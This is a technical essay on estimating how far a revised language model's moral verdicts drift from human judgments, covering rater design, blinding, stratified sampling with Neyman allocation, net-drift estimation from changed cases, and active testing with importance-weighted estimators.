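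Recent research often recommends many more raters per item. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) resampled real ratings to simulate two models, one that answered as people do and one with 30% of its answers randomly altered. They looked for the fewest ratings needed to tell the two apart reliably. In one dataset, the same 123 people rated 350 chatbot conversations for safety. Comparing majority verdicts on this dataset took 5,000 ratings, with 40 raters per conversation, while comparing the full spread of answers took 1,000, with 100 raters on each of ten conversations. On a dataset of social media comments rated for toxicity, however, one rater per comment worked best for majority verdicts.

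In these results, ten conversations may be enough to distinguish two simulated models, but they are too few to estimate a drift rate precisely. A majority-based drift rate from ten cases would have a standard error of about 8.5 points. The number of ratings needed per case also depends on the measure. Pandita and colleagues' distribution measures compare the spread of answers case by case, and with one rating per case, every spread looks like complete agreement. The random-person rate averages individual disagreements, so it doesn't need an accurate estimate of the spread in each case.

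Their other finding applies to every design, because most raters judge many items and a strict rater is strict on all of them. When the simulation of the toxicity ratings accounted for who rated which batch, the number of ratings needed to compare majority verdicts rose from 500 to 2,500. For the random-person rate, suppose that raters' personal rates of disagreement with the model have a standard deviation of 5 points. If 12 people rate 100 cases each, the choice of people adds about 1.4 points of standard error, more than the choice of cases does. If 120 people rate 10 cases each, it adds less than half a point. The evaluator should therefore recruit many raters, give each a small share of the cases, and record a rater identifier with every answer. If some cases have several raters, she can use the individual answers to report both the majority-based rate and the random-person rate.

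### When the changed cases are the contested ones

So far $e$ has been the same on every case, but a revised model may change its verdict mostly on cases that also divide people. Suppose raters err on 30% of changed cases and 8.3% of unchanged ones, which still averages 10% over the pool. With one rater per case, the observed rate is 15.1%. Correcting it with the average $e$ gives 6.4%, which is too low. Correcting each group with its own $e$ and then combining the results gives 7.8%. Repeat ratings therefore have to cover both groups.

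Rater errors distort estimates of net drift more. If the evaluator compares both models with the same human answers, an unchanged case contributes nothing, because the two losses are equal whatever the rater says. On changed cases, errors shrink the measured difference to $1-2e$ times its true value. With an $e$ of 30%, the example's improvement of 1.6 points would be measured as about 0.6.

Extra raters help little when opinion is almost evenly divided. On a case that splits 55 to 45, a single rater gives the minority verdict 45% of the time, the majority of five raters does so 41% of the time, and the majority of 101 raters about 16%. Simulations in *KαLOS finds Consensus* (2026), a study of image labelling, showed a similar limit. Agreement improved quickly with the first few raters and only slowly after six to eight, but it stayed noticeably lower when the raters belonged to two large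 camps with different conventions. On closely split cases, a majority-based rate depends on a narrow margin of opinion. The evaluator can report how many of the divergences fall on these cases, or use the random-person rate, which changes little when the majority on a close case flips.

### Blinding and the order of the queue

Raters should not see the model's answer, because some will defer to it and others will look for faults in it. If raters adopted the model's answer on one in ten of the cases where they would otherwise have disagreed, a drift rate of 7.8% would be measured as 7.0%. Raters also should not learn why a case is in the queue, since a note that the model has changed its answer suggests that something went wrong. Random audits and targeted probes should therefore look identical and arrive in one shuffled queue, and whoever resolves unclear answers should not know which cases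 are which.

A shared queue also matters because people adjust their standards to what they have recently seen. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) had 84 Harvard students act as ethics reviewers and approve or reject 240 short research proposals. The researchers had used online raters' scores to sort the proposals into ethical, ambiguous and unethical. One ambiguous proposal was to give people a plant described as an itch remedy that would actually cause itching. For half the students, a third of the proposals were unethical throughout. For the others, that share held for the first 96 proposals, then fell in steps to about 4% for the last 72.

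As unethical proposals became rare, students in that second group began rejecting ambiguous proposals of a kind they had earlier approved. The other group's standard hardly changed. The statistical test was clear (interaction coefficient 5.10, 95% interval 3.09 to 7.10), but the coefficient combines the group, the position in the queue and the proposal's ethics score, so it can't be read directly as a percentage of changed verdicts. In related experiments, participants judged whether dots were blue. The shift occurred even when they were warned that blue dots would become rarer, and even when they were paid to be consistent. It reversed when blue dots became more common.

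The evidence from repeat studies is mixed. *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Older Adults* (Devine, Neumann and colleagues, 2020) repeated the ethics task and found the shift in 60 young adults, but no significant shift in 60 adults aged 60 or over. The older group took about 2.4 seconds longer per proposal, and the researchers suggest that slower or more careful answers may protect against the effect. Levari was a co-author, so this was not an independent test. In a March 2026 comment on FORRT's *Prevalence-induced concept change*, a request for further replications, a researcher reports reproducing the first dot experiment's results, but says a student failed to replicate that experiment with online participants. Many evaluators recruit raters online, so the size of the effect in their queues is uncertain.

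Shuffling changed and unchanged cases into one queue takes so little effort that it is worth doing anyway. If the changed cases contain more clear wrongdoing and each group has its own queue, raters may judge borderline cases more leniently among the changed cases, and the evaluator will mistake part of that shift for a difference in the model. In a shuffled queue, raters judge both groups by the same standard. That standard still depends on the overall mix, so it may differ between a queue in which half the cases are changed and a random audit, in which 8% are. The evaluator should keep the mix the same for all raters and measurements, and should report it. Placing a few identical cases early and late in different raters' queues would show whether standards shifted during rating.

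### Refusals and missing answers

Some raters will skip a case, say that they can't decide, or ask for facts that the description lacks. The evaluator should record each of these separately and should not quietly replace the case with an easier one. Sending the case to another rater is reasonable, but the reference then reflects only the opinions of people willing to answer, who may differ from those who weren't. Exclusions for failed attention checks should follow a rule that is written before collection starts and does not depend on the answers to the cases being measured.

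Models also sometimes fail to answer. Li and colleagues dropped refusals and unreadable replies, which left between 762 and 847 verdicts on their 847 Reddit dilemmas, depending on the model and the language condition, so at most about a tenth of the cases had no verdict. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva put replies that offered advice without a moral judgment in a separate category. Estimating a drift rate requires a similar rule, fixed in advance, for whether a reply without a verdict counts as a divergence.

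If a share $m$ of the sampled cases has no usable comparison and the observed rate among the rest is $r$, the rate for the full sample must lie between $(1-m)r$ and $(1-m)r + m$. For example, if a tenth of the cases are missing and the rate among the rest is 7.8%, the range is 7.0% to 17.0%. Dropping the missing cases means assuming that they diverge as often as the rest, which is doubtful if people and models tend to decline the hardest ones. Reporting the range requires no more data, and a second attempt to get answers on a random subset of the missing cases can narrow it.

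## Stratified sampling by whether the verdict changed

The evaluator can use the list of changed cases to make her estimate more precise without biasing it. In *stratified sampling*, she divides the pool into two groups, or *strata*, of changed and unchanged cases. She then labels a random sample from each stratum and combines the two results, weighting each by its stratum's share of the pool.

### The estimate

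She first runs both versions of the model on the whole pool, under the same prompt and settings, and stores the verdicts. In the example pool, 800 cases fall into the changed stratum and 9,200 into the unchanged one. She then decides how many labels each stratum will get, draws that many cases at random from each, and sends them all to raters in one shuffled queue. If stratum $h$ contains $N_h$ of the $N$ cases, and the revised model diverges on a share $\hat r_h$ of the labelled ones, the estimated drift rate is

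$$\hat R = \sum_h \frac{N_h}{N}\,\hat r_h .$$

Suppose she labels 65 changed cases and 335 unchanged ones, and finds 26 divergences among the changed cases and 17 among the unchanged. The stratum rates are 40% and 5.1%, so the estimate is 0.08 × 40% + 0.92 × 5.1%, or 7.9%. A plain average of the same labels would be higher, at 43 / 400, or 10.8%, because changed cases make up 16% of the labels but only 8% of the pool.

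The estimate is unbiased because every case in a stratum has the same chance of selection. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* by counting the possible samples of $n_h$ cases from a stratum of $N_h$. Any given case appears in a fraction $n_h/N_h$ of those samples, so the sample rate in each stratum averages to the stratum's true rate, and the weighted sum averages to the pool's true rate. The proof holds for any strata and any split of the labels that gives each stratum at least one. A poor choice of strata makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it, provided the evaluator fixes the strata and the split before seeing the labels. Selection that adapts after each label needs a different correction.

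### Neyman's allocation

Leaving aside a small correction for the finite pool, the variance of the stratified estimate is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat R) = \sum_h \left(\frac{N_h}{N}\right)^2 \frac{S_h^2}{n_h},$$

where $n_h$ is the number of labels in stratum $h$ and $S_h$ is the standard deviation of the losses there. For losses of 0 and 1 with a true rate of $r_h$, $S_h$ is $\sqrt{r_h(1-r_h)}$. This comes to 0.49 for changed cases and 0.22 for unchanged ones.

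The simplest split is proportional to stratum size, which here means 32 changed cases and 368 unchanged ones. In 1934, Jerzy Neyman described a better split, which allocates labels in proportion to $N_h S_h$, the stratum's size times its standard deviation. Morikawa, Pervin and Kim (2026) show in *TS-Neyman* how to reach the best split one label at a time. Adding a label to a stratum with $n_h$ labels reduces the variance in proportion to $N_h^2 S_h^2 / [n_h(n_h+1)]$. An evaluator who always gives the next label to the stratum with the largest reduction has the best possible split at every budget. In the example, this gives 65 changed cases and 335 unchanged ones.

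With 400 labels, the random audit has a standard error of 1.34 percentage points. Proportional allocation reduces it to 1.25 and Neyman allocation to 1.20. The finite-pool correction multiplies each stratum's variance by $1 - n_h/N_h$, since labelling part of a stratum leaves less of it unknown. This would reduce the Neyman figure to 1.17. *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* (Fogliato, Patil and colleagues, 2024) shows that, for large strata, Neyman allocation is at least as precise as proportional allocation, which is at least as precise as random sampling. The comparison between Neyman and proportional allocation assumes that the evaluator knows the standard deviation within each stratum.

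The gain in the example is modest because 460 of the 780 divergences are among the 9,200 unchanged cases, and the stratification doesn't help locate them within that group. Proportional stratification removes only the variance due to the difference between the two strata's rates, which is 12.5% of the total. Under Neyman allocation, five-sixths of the remaining variance comes from the unchanged stratum. Still, a random audit would need about 500 labels to match the precision of the Neyman design with 400, so running the old model over the pool saves the evaluator about 100 human labels.

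### Net drift from changed cases alone

Stratification helps much more with net drift. The two versions' losses cancel on unchanged cases, so only the changed cases need labels.

With two possible verdicts, if the revised model diverges on a share $q$ of changed cases, the old model diverges on the other $1-q$. For a verdict change rate $c$,

$$\text{net drift} = c\,\bigl[q-(1-q)\bigr] = c\,(2q-1).$$

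In the example, this is 0.08 × (40% − 60%) = −1.6 points, as stated earlier. The break-even point is 50% divergence among the targeted labels, so a reviewer would be wrong to conclude from the 40% that the revision made the model worse.

If all $m$ labels go to changed cases, the standard error of the estimated net drift is $2c\sqrt{q(1-q)/m}$. With 400 labels, it is 0.39 points, so the estimated improvement would typically be about four standard errors from zero. A random sample of 400 cases has a standard error of 1.41 points, too large to tell an improvement of 1.6 points from no change. The error is larger because only about 32 of the sampled cases are changed ones, and the rest contribute zeros that the evaluator already knew. She would need about 5,200 random labels to match 400 on changed cases. The finite-pool correction also matters more when she samples only changed cases, because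 she has labelled half of them. It lowers the standard error from 0.39 to about 0.28 points, and labelling all 800 would remove the sampling error.

These labels don't give the pool's drift rate, so an evaluator who wants both numbers has to compromise.

| Labels on changed / unchanged cases | Standard error, drift rate | Standard error, net drift |
|---|---|---|
| Random audit, about 32 / 368 | 1.34 points | 1.41 points |
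| Proportional, 32 / 368 | 1.25 | 1.39 |
| Neyman, 65 / 335 | 1.20 | 0.97 |
| 150 / 250 | 1.31 | 0.64 |
| 200 / 200 | 1.44 | 0.55 |
| 400 / 0 | no estimate | 0.39 |

The split of 150 and 250 looks like a good choice for this pool. It measures the drift rate about as well as a random audit and has less than half the audit's standard error for net drift. An evaluator who also wants to find individual failures has another reason to label more of the changed cases.

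### Earlier work on comparing two models

*Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) traces the idea behind the net drift estimate to McNemar's 1947 work on paired comparisons, where only the pairs with different outcomes carry information. *Active Comparison of Prediction Models* (Sawade, Landwehr and Scheffer, 2012) applied the idea to labelling budgets, looking for the sampling rule that gives a statistical test the best chance of telling a baseline model from a challenger. For two-way classification, if the evaluator has no idea which model is right on a given case, the rule reduces to uniform sampling from the cases where the models differ. The number of labels needed is then multiplied by the share of such cases in the pool. This matches the example, where 32 labels on changed cases measure net drift about as well as 400 random ones.

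Sawade and colleagues tested their methods on spam filtering, object recognition and two regression problems, repeating each evaluation 5,000 times. When they compared two models, active selection needed 70% to 90% fewer labels than random sampling to find the better one equally reliably. The full rule, which uses the models' probabilities to estimate which is right, did only marginally better than the simpler versions that ignore them. The full rule also gives a small chance of selection to cases on which the models agree, because the estimator has to work out the share of differing cases from the sample. An evaluator with a fixed pool knows that share exactly.

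Balachandran adds a stage that requires no labels. Net drift can't exceed the verdict change rate, so a revision passes if that rate is below the evaluator's tolerance. The example revision changes 8% of verdicts, so it would need labels under a tolerance of 1 point. In his experiments on 785 pairs of models, 56% of harmless updates passed without labels. The rest needed a median of 327 labels, compared with 2,906 when he sampled cases uniformly. The experiments covered classification tasks, with language models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, so they support the method's arithmetic but don't show how often revisions of a large chatbot would pass.

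### When agreement does not cancel

Balachandran's condition for the cancellation is that the loss depends only on the model's prediction and the true label. A comparison of verdicts with a human reference meets this condition, but a rating of how well the model argued for its verdict does not, because two versions can reach the same verdict for reasons that people rate very differently. Losses based on the model's stated confidence don't meet it either, although he extends the method to some of them.

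For each case, the evaluator must also compare both versions' stored verdicts with the same human answer. If the evaluator instead reuses last year's labels for the old model and collects new ones for the revised model, a case whose verdict did not change can count as a divergence for one version and an agreement for the other.

She has to score the stored verdicts. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that models sometimes answer the identical question differently, so much of an 8% verdict change rate could be noise between runs. The estimate is still unbiased for the stored verdicts. But if she queries the models again after drawing the sample, the verdicts in some "unchanged" cases will have changed, and she will have no labels for those cases.

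With more than two possible verdicts, both versions can be wrong on a changed case. The labels on changed cases are still enough, but the evaluator has to score each version against the human answer instead of inferring the old model's 60% from the revised model's 40%.

Cancellation also applies only to differences in average loss. *Agnostic Multi-Group Active Learning* (2023) points out that labelling only the disagreements is not enough to decide which of two models has the lower error in its worst group. Suppose a revision raises the divergence rate by 2 points on medical cases and lowers it by 3 points on family quarrels. If the rates were 5% on medical cases and 12% on family quarrels before the revision, the worst rate falls from 12% to 9%. If they were 12% and 8%, the worst rate rises from 12% to 14%. The labels on changed cases would be the same in both situations.

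A similar problem affects the F1 score, which combines the share of a model's "not acceptable" verdicts that are right with the share of truly unacceptable cases it catches. *When Disagreement Labels Do Not Identify F1 Rankings* (Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with ten items and two classifiers. The classifiers disagree on three items, all of which the first calls positive, and one of them really is. Both classifiers call three of the other items positive and four negative. Labeling the three disagreements doesn't determine which classifier has the higher F1 score, even if the evaluator also knows that exactly four of the ten items are positive. The first classifier scores 1/5 and the second 0 if the other three positives are among the items both call negative, but the first scores 4/5 and the second 6/7 if they are the items both call positive.

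To see how often this happens, Fernández-Barrios and colleagues reused predictions from 3,200 pairs of classifiers on data such as medical surveys and network traffic. In the data they had set aside for the final analysis, either model could still have been ahead by at least 0.01 in about 21% of comparisons, even after every disagreement was labelled. These are possible reversals, not errors that occurred. An evaluator needs some labels on unchanged cases to report F1, but none to estimate the difference in drift rates.

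### Finer strata

Most of the uncertainty about the drift rate comes from the unchanged cases, so the best way to improve the estimate is to divide them further. Any information available before labelling can define a stratum. Topic is the easiest to obtain. Change in confidence is another option. If the revised model's confidence that an act is acceptable falls from 95% to 55%, the verdict stays the same, but the case deserves more suspicion than one where the confidence did not change. Predicted controversy is also promising, since Russo and colleagues found that the gap between models and people grows as people agree less with each other.

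Suppose a prediction of controversy flags 1,200 of the unchanged cases, and the revised model diverges from people on 25% of those and 2% of the other 8,000, which still makes 460 divergences in total. Neyman allocation then gives 77 labels to changed cases, 102 to flagged cases and 221 to the rest, and the standard error falls from 1.20 to 1.02 points. A random audit would need about 700 labels to reach the same standard error. Proportional allocation over the same three strata gives a standard error of 1.20, so here the choice of Neyman allocation matters as much as the extra stratum.

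Fogliato and colleagues prove that, given an accurate prediction of each case's expected loss, the best way to form strata is to group cases by those predictions alone, so that the predictions within each stratum are as similar as possible. The standard clustering method k-means does this. They tested this approach on an image classifier across many datasets, with ten strata each. Compared with random sampling, the squared error was about ten times lower on some datasets and no lower on others. Strata based on predicted performance usually worked better than strata based on image content. This suggests that dividing moral cases by a reasonable forecast of divergence will help more than dividing them by topic, although the study did not include moral judgments.

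The labeling budget limits how fine the strata can be. Under proportional allocation, a stratum of ten cases in the example pool would get 0.4 of a label, which rounds to zero, so those cases could never be selected. One label per stratum is enough to keep the estimate unbiased but not to measure the variation within the stratum. The evaluator should therefore merge small strata until each can have at least two labels, and preferably many more.

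### Pilots and misleading zeros

Neyman allocation requires standard deviations that the evaluator doesn't have before she collects labels, but a rough guess is often enough. If she expected divergence on 20% of changed cases and 10% of unchanged ones, and both guesses were wrong by a factor of two, she would label 42 changed cases and 358 unchanged ones. Her standard error would be 1.22 points instead of the optimal 1.20. She could use the rates from the previous revision as her guess.

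Wrongly assuming that a large stratum has almost no divergences makes the estimate much less precise. If she assumed a rate of 0.1% for the unchanged cases, she would give them only 170 labels, and the standard error would be 1.56 points, larger than that of a random audit. Fogliato and colleagues saw this problem on one image dataset. The method gave too few labels to the cases on which the model was most confident, even though its accuracy on them varied considerably. They recommend proportional allocation as the default, and Neyman allocation only when the predictions are well calibrated, meaning that predicted error rates match observed ones.

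A small pilot sample can produce this mistake. If the evaluator labels 20 unchanged cases first, the chance that none of them shows a divergence is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. The estimated standard deviation is then zero, and the formula assigns the stratum no more labels. Stopping there also biases the final estimate if it includes the pilot labels, because she stops early only when the observed rate is zero. If she would otherwise have labeled 335 unchanged cases, her estimate of the pool's drift rate would average about 6.2% instead of 7.8%.

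Morikawa and colleagues measured how much precision such rules lose. They simulated a pool of 100,000 cases in five strata, with error rates from 2% in the largest to 35% in the smallest, and compared each method's squared error with that of the ideal split, which uses the true standard deviations. Giving every stratum the same number of labels raised the squared error by 36% to 49%. Rules that relied on estimates from a small pilot did far worse. A two-stage version had 4 to 38 times the ideal squared error, depending on the budget, and a version that updated its estimates after each label had 5 to 79 times. On real comments from a toxicity dataset, the updating version gave 1,506 of 2,000 labels to the fifth of the comments on which the classifier was least confident, while the ideal split would have given them 703.

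Their own method replaces each estimated variance with a random draw from the range of plausible values. A stratum with few labels has a wide range, so its draw is sometimes high enough that it gets another label even if its first few cases showed no errors. In the simulation with rare errors, the method's squared error stayed within about 15% of the ideal. *Near Optimal Stratified Sampling* (Yu, Zhai and Sra, 2019) had earlier proposed two algorithms that learn the variances while estimating the error, and proved that no method could improve on the algorithms' rate by more than logarithmic factors.

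An evaluator who sends all her cases to raters at once can't use a label-by-label method. She can instead divide the labels among strata using guessed rates, assume a rate of at least a few percent in any large stratum, and set a minimum number of labels for each stratum. If she runs a pilot, she can avoid bias by using it only to choose the split and basing the estimate on new labels, or by averaging separate estimates from the pilot and the main sample with weights she fixed beforehand. In further simulations by Morikawa and colleagues, pilots of five to ten cases per stratum were enough, but the outcomes were continuous measurements. If divergences occur in 5% of cases, a pilot of ten would find none 60% of the time.

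Minimum quotas also protect small groups. Neyman allocation is designed to estimate the overall average precisely, and Morikawa and colleagues warn that it can leave few labels for small groups that matter for fairness or safety.

### A test on language models

Liu and colleagues tried to get most of the benefit of Neyman allocation without pilot labels by using a smaller, cheaper language model to predict where a larger one would make mistakes. The smaller model answered every question ten times. The researchers calculated the *semantic entropy* of its answers, which measures how much they vary in meaning and is zero when all ten agree. They put the questions with zero entropy in one stratum and divided the rest into four strata of equal size by increasing entropy.

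To split the labels, they replace the unknown standard deviation in each stratum with

$$\sqrt{p_h(1-p_h)} + 0.75,$$

where $p_h$ is the average share of the smaller model's answers that match its most common one. The added 0.75 protects strata where the small model always agrees with itself, which would otherwise get almost no labels. It also keeps the split cautious. The square root is never more than 0.5, so a question in the most uncertain stratum is at most 1.67 times as likely to get a label as one in the most certain stratum. In the example pool, the Neyman ratio between changed and unchanged cases is 2.25.

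The researchers used four benchmarks: two broad tests of academic knowledge, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, and a test of reasoning about images. The models came from the Qwen and GPT-5.4 families. Because every question had a known answer, the researchers could calculate the true error rate and compare it with estimates from 3,000 simulated samples at each budget. With 70 labels, their method had up to 28% lower squared error than uniform sampling, which means a standard error about 15% smaller. It matched the precision of uniform sampling with 15.0% to 28.0% fewer labels, depending on the benchmark, and 22.9% fewer on average. On one of the knowledge tests, 144 labels gave the same precision as 200 uniformly sampled ones.

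The advantage over uniform sampling is more convincing than the differences between versions of the method, because it appeared on every benchmark and at every budget. On one benchmark, five strata gave a lower average squared error than two, three or eight, but the difference between five and eight was under two percentage points. In the same set of experiments, the approximate split beat the ideal one at a budget of 100 labels, with 80.7% of the squared error of uniform sampling against 85.7%. Apart from rounding, an approximation cannot beat the optimum for the same strata, so differences of a few points are probably simulation noise.

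The savings are similar to those in the example pool, where Neyman allocation reduces the squared error by 20%. But exam questions have correct answers, and when a small model's answers to a question vary, it is natural to suspect that a larger model may get it wrong. A moral verdict can differ from people's judgment even when both models give it every time, and semantic entropy would place such a case in the stratum that gets the fewest labels per case. The estimate would still be unbiased, but the savings could disappear. An evaluator could check this without collecting new labels by applying the method to the unchanged cases of a revision she has already labeled and comparing the divergence rates across the strata.

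## Active testing with importance weights

Stratified sampling gives every case in a stratum the same chance of selection. *Active testing* can set the chance separately for each case and revise it as labels come in, so an evaluator can use a detailed forecast of where the model diverges from people. Kossen and colleagues set out the method in 2021, using weights that Farquhar and colleagues had derived to remove the bias caused by selective labelling.

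### Weighting a single draw

Suppose a pool has four cases and the model diverges from people only on the first, so the drift rate is 25%. The evaluator suspects the first case, so she gives it a selection score of 0.4 and the others 0.2 each, then draws one case with those probabilities. Over many repetitions, the loss she observes averages 40%.

She can correct this by dividing each loss by $N q_i$, where $q_i$ is the probability of drawing case $i$. (Earlier, $p_i$ was the chance that a case gets a label at any point, whereas $q_i$ refers to one draw.) A case that comes up twice as often then counts half as much each time, and the two effects cancel:

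$$\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\ell_i}{N q_i}\right] = \sum_{i=1}^{N} q_i\,\frac{\ell_i}{N q_i} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i = R .$$

In the example, she gets 1 / (4 × 0.4) = 62.5% with probability 0.4 and zero otherwise, which averages to 25%. Statisticians call this *importance weighting*. It works for any selection scores above zero.

### Why the second draw needs more than a weight

If the evaluator returned each case to the pool after drawing it, the same weight would be correct for every draw. But she would sometimes pay for the same case twice, so active testing normally draws without replacement and rescales the remaining scores to sum to 1. If case 1 is drawn first, each of the other three has a 1/3 chance on the second draw. If another case is drawn first, case 1 has a 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5 chance, and the other two have 0.25 each.

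The two labels can come from twelve ordered pairs of cases. The divergent case, case 1, comes first in three pairs, which have a total probability of 0.4. It comes second in another three, which have a total probability of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. The other six pairs don't include it. The plain average is 50% whenever the sample contains case 1 and 0% otherwise, so its expected value is 0.7 × 50% = 35%.

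Weighting each loss by $1/(N q)$ no longer removes the bias, and the expected estimate is too low, at 20%. The second draw comes only from the three remaining cases, so its expected weighted loss is the sum of those three losses divided by $N$. If case 1 came first, the second draw contributes nothing, even though the evaluator already knows the pool contains one divergence.

The *plain unbiased risk estimator*, or PURE, adds back what she knows. For the draw at step $m$ it calculates

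$$a_m = \frac{\ell_{i_m}}{N q_m} + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{m-1}\ell_{i_t} ,$$

where $i_m$ is the case drawn at that step and $q_m$ is the probability it had of being drawn then. The sum counts the divergences she has already found, and the first term estimates the contribution of the cases that were still unlabelled. Each $a_m$ therefore averages to $R$ whatever she drew before, and so does their mean, which is the PURE estimate.

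Without the missing term, the simple weights underestimate the rate by the number of divergences already found, averaged over the draws and divided by $N$. With 400 labels from the example pool of 10,000, this shortfall is about 0.2 percentage points under the selection rule recommended below. It grows quickly when the labels cover a large part of the pool.

### The levelled estimator

PURE treats early and late draws differently for no good reason. If the evaluator drew two of the four cases uniformly at random, PURE would multiply the first loss by 1.25 and the second by 0.75. The *levelled unbiased risk estimator*, or LURE, corrects this by giving later terms more weight. It multiplies each $a_m$ by

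$$c_m = \frac{N(N-M)}{(N-m)(N-m+1)}$$

before averaging. These factors add up to $M$, so the result is still unbiased. Collecting the terms for each labelled case gives

$$\hat R_{\text{LURE}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} v_m\,\ell_{i_m}, \qquad v_m = 1 + \frac{N-M}{N-m}\left(\frac{1}{u_m} - 1\right).$$

Here $N$ is the size of the pool, $M$ is the total number of labels, $m$ numbers the draws from 1 to $M$, and $v_m$ is the weight on the case drawn at step $m$. Before that draw, $N-m+1$ cases remain, so the ratio $u_m = (N-m+1)\,q_m$ is the chosen case's probability divided by its probability under a uniform draw. If the ratio is above 1, she favoured the case, and its weight falls below 1. Under uniform selection every weight is exactly 1, and LURE becomes the plain average.

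In the four-case pool, the divergent case has a weight of 1 + (2/3)(1/1.6 − 1) = 0.75 if it comes first and 1 + (1/1.5 − 1) = 0.667 if it comes second. Dividing each weight by the number of labels, two, gives estimates of 37.5% and 33.3%.

| Divergent case | Chance | Plain average | Simple weights | PURE | LURE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawn first | 0.4 | 50% | 31.25% | 43.75% | 37.5% |
| Drawn second | 0.3 | 50% | 25% | 25% | 33.3% |
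| Not drawn | 0.3 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Expected estimate | | 35% | 20% | 25% | 25% |
| Standard error, points | | 22.9 | 13.3 | 18.1 | 16.5 |

Two labels drawn uniformly would also give an unbiased estimate, but with a standard error of 25 points. Farquhar and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition on the selection probabilities, LURE's variance is never higher than PURE's. They recommend LURE in every case.

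LURE is unbiased even if $q_m$ depends on everything the evaluator has learned so far, including earlier labels, provided she fixes $M$ in advance, gives every remaining case a nonzero chance of being drawn, and records $q_m$ at each draw. If the scores don't change as labels arrive, she can draw all 400 cases and store their probabilities before any rater starts. The cases can then go to raters in one shuffled queue, because LURE uses the order of drawing, not the order of rating.

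A single LURE estimate can fall outside the possible range. If the model diverged on all four cases and the evaluator drew cases 2 and 3, LURE would give 125%, although the average over all possible samples would still be 100%. Purificato, Bucarelli and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Label, Evaluate*, reject LURE because it can overestimate accuracy in this way. They calculate that with 450 labels from 500 cases, LURE would give a perfect model an accuracy of 1.724.

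That calculation keeps the selection probability at 1/500 for every draw, but in uniform sampling without replacement it rises from 1/500 to 1/51 as the pool shrinks. With the correct probabilities, every LURE weight is 1 and the perfect model's estimated accuracy is exactly 1, whereas the simple $1/(Nq)$ weights that they use instead would give 0.551.

### The best selection rule

The weights remove the bias under any selection rule, but the choice of rule determines the variance. For a single draw, the variance is

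$$\mathrm{Var} = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\ell_i^2}{q_i} - R^2 .$$

If the evaluator knew the losses, she could select cases in proportion to them. In the example pool, each of the 780 divergent cases would have a selection probability of 1/780, and every draw would give an estimate of 780 / 10,000 = 7.8%. Farquhar and colleagues prove that PURE and LURE are then exact for any number of labels. She would not need a sample if she knew the losses, but the result shows what a good forecast should approximate.

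In practice she has a predicted chance $s_i$ that people disagree with the model's verdict on case $i$. She can replace the unknown $\ell_i^2$ in the formula with its expected value and look for the probabilities that make the sum smallest. At the minimum, shifting a little probability from one case to another must leave the sum unchanged. This requires $\mathbb{E}[\ell_i^2]/q_i^2$ to be equal for all cases, which gives

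$$q_i \propto \sqrt{\mathbb{E}[\ell_i^2]} .$$

A loss of 0 or 1 equals its own square, so the rule for a drift rate is $q_i \propto \sqrt{s_i}$. A case with a 36% predicted chance of divergence gets three times the selection probability of a case with a 4% chance, even though its predicted chance is nine times as high.

The literature gives two versions of this rule. Kossen and colleagues select in proportion to the expected loss, which here would be $s_i$, and *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (Berrada and colleagues) does the same. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* points out that the square root of the expected squared loss is the better choice when the true loss is unknown. *Sample Efficient Model Evaluation* (Yilmaz, Hayes and colleagues, 2021) also derives a rule of this form.

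For a drift rate, if the predictions are accurate on average and none is zero, selecting cases in proportion to $s_i$ gives the same single-draw variance as selecting them uniformly, because the expected value of $\frac{1}{N^2}\sum \ell_i^2/q_i$ is $R$ either way. The evaluator finds more divergences, but each typically counts for less, and the occasional divergence on a low-scored case has a weight large enough to cancel the gain.

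Suppose she correctly predicts divergence rates of 40% for changed cases and 5% for unchanged ones in the example pool. With 400 labels, a random audit and selection by $s_i$ both have a standard error of 1.34 percentage points, ignoring the effect of the finite pool. Selection by $\sqrt{s_i}$ reduces it to 1.22. If she can also identify the 1,200 unchanged cases that have a 25% divergence rate, it falls to 1.05.

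Neyman allocation with the same information gives 1.20 and 1.02. Stratification does slightly better because it fixes the number of labels in each group, whereas in active testing that number is random. Stratification is therefore the better choice when the forecast only sorts cases into a few groups. Active testing is more useful when the forecast differs from case to case or improves as labels arrive.

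### Choosing a surrogate

The predictions come from a surrogate, a model that estimates how people will label each case. For moral verdicts, it could be a second language model that is given some cases with their human answers and predicts the rest. If the revised model's verdict is "acceptable" and the surrogate gives a 30% chance that people will answer "not acceptable", then $s_i$ is 0.3. An inaccurate surrogate increases the variance but doesn't bias the estimate, because the weights use the actual selection probabilities.

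The easiest surrogate to obtain is the revised model itself, with its own uncertainty as the forecast. Kossen and colleagues advise against this in most cases, because the surrogate's predictions always match the model's, so confident mistakes get low scores. In one experiment they trained an image classifier, ResNet-18, on only 250 pictures of clothing, then estimated its loss on 5,000 others. Selecting cases by the classifier's own uncertainty gave worse estimates than random sampling. A random forest, a simpler method that combines many decision trees, gave the best estimates of the surrogates they tried. They attribute its success to making different mistakes from the classifier, which allowed it to flag the classifier's errors.

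The same problem can affect any surrogate closely related to the revised model, such as the old version or another model trained on the same data. If both models confidently give the same wrong answer, the surrogate assigns that case a low score. Suppose the surrogate shares most of the revised model's errors on unchanged verdicts and predicts divergence on 0.5% of them instead of the true 5%. The standard error would then be about 1.4 points with selection by $\sqrt{s_i}$, no better than a random audit, and more than 2.5 points with selection by $s_i$.

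Yilmaz and colleagues also found that relying on the evaluated model's probabilities led to overconfidence, especially when they were very close to 0 or 1, so they used a different estimate instead. Setting a minimum selection probability also limits the effect of this overconfidence.

Combining several surrogates also makes the estimates more precise. Kossen and colleagues varied the size of their surrogate networks and the number they averaged. Increasing either helped, but adding networks seemed to help more. Five averaged copies of ResNet-18 did better than one ResNet-50, a much deeper network. The copies had the same training data and differed only in their random starting points and training, so even modest diversity was useful.

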